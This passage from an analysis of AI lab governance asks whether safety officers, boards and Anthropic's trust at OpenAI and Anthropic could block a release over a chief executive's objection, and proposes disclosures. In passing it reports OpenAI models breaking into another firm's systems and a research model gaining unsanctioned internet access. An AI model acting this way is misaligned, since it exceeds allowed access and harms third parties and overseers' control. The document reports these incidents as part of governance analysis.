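Madry led OpenAI's Preparedness team from its creation until the company moved him to a research project nine months later. Candela took over, at first with Lilian Weng, another safety leader, and moved to other work in 2025. Nobody has reported that Madry or Candela left over a disagreement about a release. But OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 without a permanent Head of Preparedness, so it evidently didn't consider the post essential to a major release.

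The $555,000 salary in OpenAI's December 2025 advertisement shows that the company wanted a senior person, but not that the person would have authority. The equity gives the officer the same interest in the share price as other executives. Sam Altman announced in February 2026 that Scandinaro would take the job.

The organisation around the post changed within months. In July, OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left and the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). The merger could help safety staff see problems earlier, since they would work beside the people training the models. But a safety leader who wants to stop a project may have to persuade a boss responsible for its success.

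The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin that the company still had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the new head of safety, Saachi Jain (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report, and Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

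The two accounts differ over the word "disbanded" but describe largely the same arrangement. Senior staff are now responsible for separate subjects, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The quoted statement doesn't mention Scandinaro or a Head of Preparedness, so it is unclear what authority that post still has.

Splitting the work can improve each part, because a biologist is better placed than a generalist to judge a biological test. But some dangers span more than one area. A model that is moderately good at both hacking and automating research might be more dangerous than either area's leader would conclude alone. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could combine the findings, but both have to rely on other people's summaries.

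In October David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). American nuclear plants have resident inspectors who work for a government regulator, not the plant's owner. Robinson's criticism came as he left, and the open letter by Korbak and colleagues came after OpenAI had dismissed them. Colleagues who stayed may be silent because they disagree with these critics or because they feel less free to talk.

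### Is Anthropic's board a third line?

An officer who disagrees with the chief executive needs someone to appeal to. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued in 2024 that the company's board could hear such appeals. He called the board, supported by the Long-Term Benefit Trust and outside partners, the third line of defence because it offered an independent view from people who had not developed or carried out the plans. He also wrote that the board was ultimately responsible for signing off on decisions such as releasing new frontier models.

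A reader replied that Bowman's description was misleading. The board then had four members, two of them executives and one an investor, and Dario Amodei had certainly taken part in the plans. The trust could elect some directors but had been slow to do so, and its trustees lacked expertise in AI safety. Another participant defended the description, arguing that the trust would be able to choose three of five directors from November 2024, but the trust had not yet made the appointments on which this defence depended.

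The board has since moved closer to Bowman's description. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), lists the board's seven seats as of early October 2026. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and holders of preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan to three of its four seats, and the fourth had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

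That vacancy could have decided a dispute between the officer and the chief executive. Suppose the officer had appealed to the board, and the trust's three directors had supported the officer while the other three supported Amodei. The vote would have been 3–3, and Amodei, as chief executive, would have broken the tie. He would have lost the casting vote if the board had found he had a conflict of interest, but a disagreement about whether a model is safe might not count as one. With the seat filled, the trust's directors could have won 4–3.

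Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the securities filing for its planned share sale, describes the trust's directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, a count that can include empty seats. Daniela Amodei chairs the board, so both its chair and its tie-breaker are executives.

Just before the sale closes, Anthropic will issue a single special share to a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on most matters, including the election of every director the trust doesn't choose, and public shareholders will hold the other 49.9%. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes will be cast in the same proportions as the public's. The share will cease to exist if fewer than three founders remain in the joint company for 90 days.

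This should protect Anthropic from pressure by investors who want faster releases. They could sell their shares, but they couldn't vote out the directors. It does nothing about pressure from the founders. If the chief executive and the officer disagree, both may be founders, and the other five founders would then be deciding between two old colleagues, with their own shares at stake.

Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, a status that lets a company operate without a majority of independent directors. The trust's four seats could provide that majority anyway, but only as long as the trust fills them with people willing to overrule management.

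The trust is the part of the structure with the least financial interest in a release. Its power to elect and remove most of the directors does not expire. In October it had four trustees and an empty fifth seat. Lichtenberg lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

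He is probably right, though this matters less than it did in 2024. The trustees can now order an outside review of a Risk Report, so they don't need to find the flaw in a safety argument themselves, but they do need to know when to order one. Anthropic has to brief them regularly on training, tests, safeguards and risk analysis, but its own staff prepare those briefings. An officer who had lost an argument with the chief executive might be the only person with both the knowledge and the motive to tell the trustees what to look for.

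It is also unclear how secure the trust is. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Anthropic will give its employees a special class of shares with voting rights only on limited matters. Loops found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that gives anyone the power to override the trust, and inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement, which was unpublished in early October.

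Employees might use their votes to defend the trust, since many joined because of its mission, but OpenAI's history suggests they might not. Although OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and did so in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The staff's reasons included loyalty and doubts about the board's conduct, but many also held shares whose value depended on the company's survival.

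Bowman also claims that the board signs off on new models, but this no longer fits Anthropic's policy. The board now sees a Risk Report only after the two executives have approved it, so it is further from the decision even though Anthropic has made it more independent. Even independent directors can't do the work of internal auditors, the usual third line, if they rely on what management tells them.

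### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held something back in 2026, and each time the public heard about it from the company or its chief executive. In August OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models, and stopped some training, because of concerns about security and alignment (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*). OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model got limited access to the internet, as it described in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

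OpenAI announced these steps as a company, and there appears to be no public record of who ordered either one or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it. Altman may have agreed at once, or an engineer may have stopped the work and told him afterwards, as OpenAI now expects its teams to do in response to the most serious alerts.

The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can stop work it has already started and paid for, but weaker evidence that its overseers can resist pressure to release. In July the company's models had attacked another firm, so executives had reasons to be careful even without the overseers, including lawsuits and regulators. It is harder for an officer to resist when nothing has gone wrong yet, the product is ready, and the case for waiting rests on what might happen.

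Anthropic's pause looks closer to that test. Amodei wrote in a November 30 essay that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). No disaster seems to have forced the decision. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had read the company's securities filing as ruling out a unilateral slowdown at the frontier. If he was right, Anthropic went further in November than it had told investors it would.

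Amodei announced the pause, but McCandlish may have proposed it or argued for it for months. There is no public sign that they disagreed. An officer who opposes a release isn't resisting pressure if the chief executive has already decided to wait.

The pause applies to general releases, so on its own it needn't stop Anthropic from training new models or using them internally. In the same essay, Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he is convinced the industry must slow down. Anthropic had said earlier in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, where the danger comes mainly from what models do inside the company. Holding back a public release protects outsiders from misuse and gives up revenue, but the company could still use the models to speed up development of their successors.

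No public record appears to show an officer at any frontier developer blocking a release over the chief executive's objection. The two delays at OpenAI that Kolter described come closest, but a board committee requested them, and it is unclear from reports of his testimony whether Altman objected.

The absence of public refusals is only limited evidence that an officer can't resist pressure. If an independent officer would refuse one release in ten, and half of those refusals would become public, each release would have a 5% chance of producing a public refusal. The chance of no public refusals in twenty releases would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. For an officer who never refused, it would be 100%. A reader who initially thought the two kinds of officer equally likely would then put the chance that the officer is independent at 0.36 ÷ 1.36, or about 26%.

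The numbers are invented to illustrate the inference. The lack of public refusals is weak evidence against the officers' ability to resist pressure. It would be weaker still if refusals nearly always stayed secret, which is plausible because a company has little reason to announce that its safety officer rejected a product. The best officers might also never have to refuse. If a chief executive knows that the officer will reject a model without better filters, the team will build the filters first, and the officer will sign.

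An officer's influence inside the company would show up as changes to a release, such as a three-week delay while engineers fixed a weakness, or a feature withheld from the first version. OpenAI records its advisory group's reasoning and Anthropic passes internal objections to its board. These documents could show whether such changes happen, but outsiders see almost none of them.

### What the companies could disclose

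Outside ratings can't fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic and OpenAI each an overall C+ in its AI Safety Index of December 2025. Earlier that year SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored Anthropic's risk management at 35% and OpenAI's at 33%. Both are overall marks, and governance is one of six subjects in the institute's index and one of four in SaferAI's ratings. Both also predate OpenAI's reorganisation and Anthropic's filing.

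Raters can check whether a company has a risk officer, a reporting line to the board and a whistleblower policy. But two companies could score the same on all three even if one's officer had stopped a launch and the other's had signed off on everything. Raters can't tell them apart without evidence that only the companies hold.

The most useful evidence would be a record of decisions. For each major release, a company could log the date the officer or committee received the evidence, what they recommended, what the chief executive wanted at that time and what the company did. It could publish the totals annually. A refusal that stood despite the chief executive's objection would show that an officer could resist pressure, at least at that company. If the chief executive overruled the refusal, the record would show that the officer objected but could not stop the release. If the record contained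 only approvals, the number of releases that changed after the officer's comments would help show whether the review had any influence.

Companies would need to treat pauses the same way. Anthropic could say who proposed the November pause, whether the officer had asked for it earlier, and who can end it. Who can end it may matter most, because the commercial cost of a pause grows every week, and an officer who agreed with the chief executive in November might by March be the only one who wants to continue the pause.

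People may stop writing down their disagreements if they expect the company to publish full minutes. Publishing only totals, without names or reasons, would reduce that risk. The company could also wait six months before publishing to avoid revealing an unreleased product.

Staffing is easier. Both companies could publish how many people work mainly for these overseers, the overseers' budgets, what share of their time they spend on other jobs, who sets their pay, and who can remove them. Companies listed on American stock exchanges have to report the departure of certain top executives within four business days. A Responsible Scaling Officer is unlikely to fall under that rule because of the post alone, but Anthropic could announce changes in the post on the same schedule. The public could then see, for example, whether an officer had left a week before a disputed launch.

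Anthropic could also publish the trust agreement and the related voting agreement, if it hasn't already done so during its share sale. Until outsiders know who can dissolve the trust and how, they can't tell how much its support would help an officer in a dispute.

Somebody other than the two executives should vouch for the record. The trust could do so in its closing commentary in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take" the company's progress towards its charter "on faith". The trustees could ask the officer privately whether they had opposed any release that year and what had happened next. They could then publish the number of objections and the number that the company overruled.
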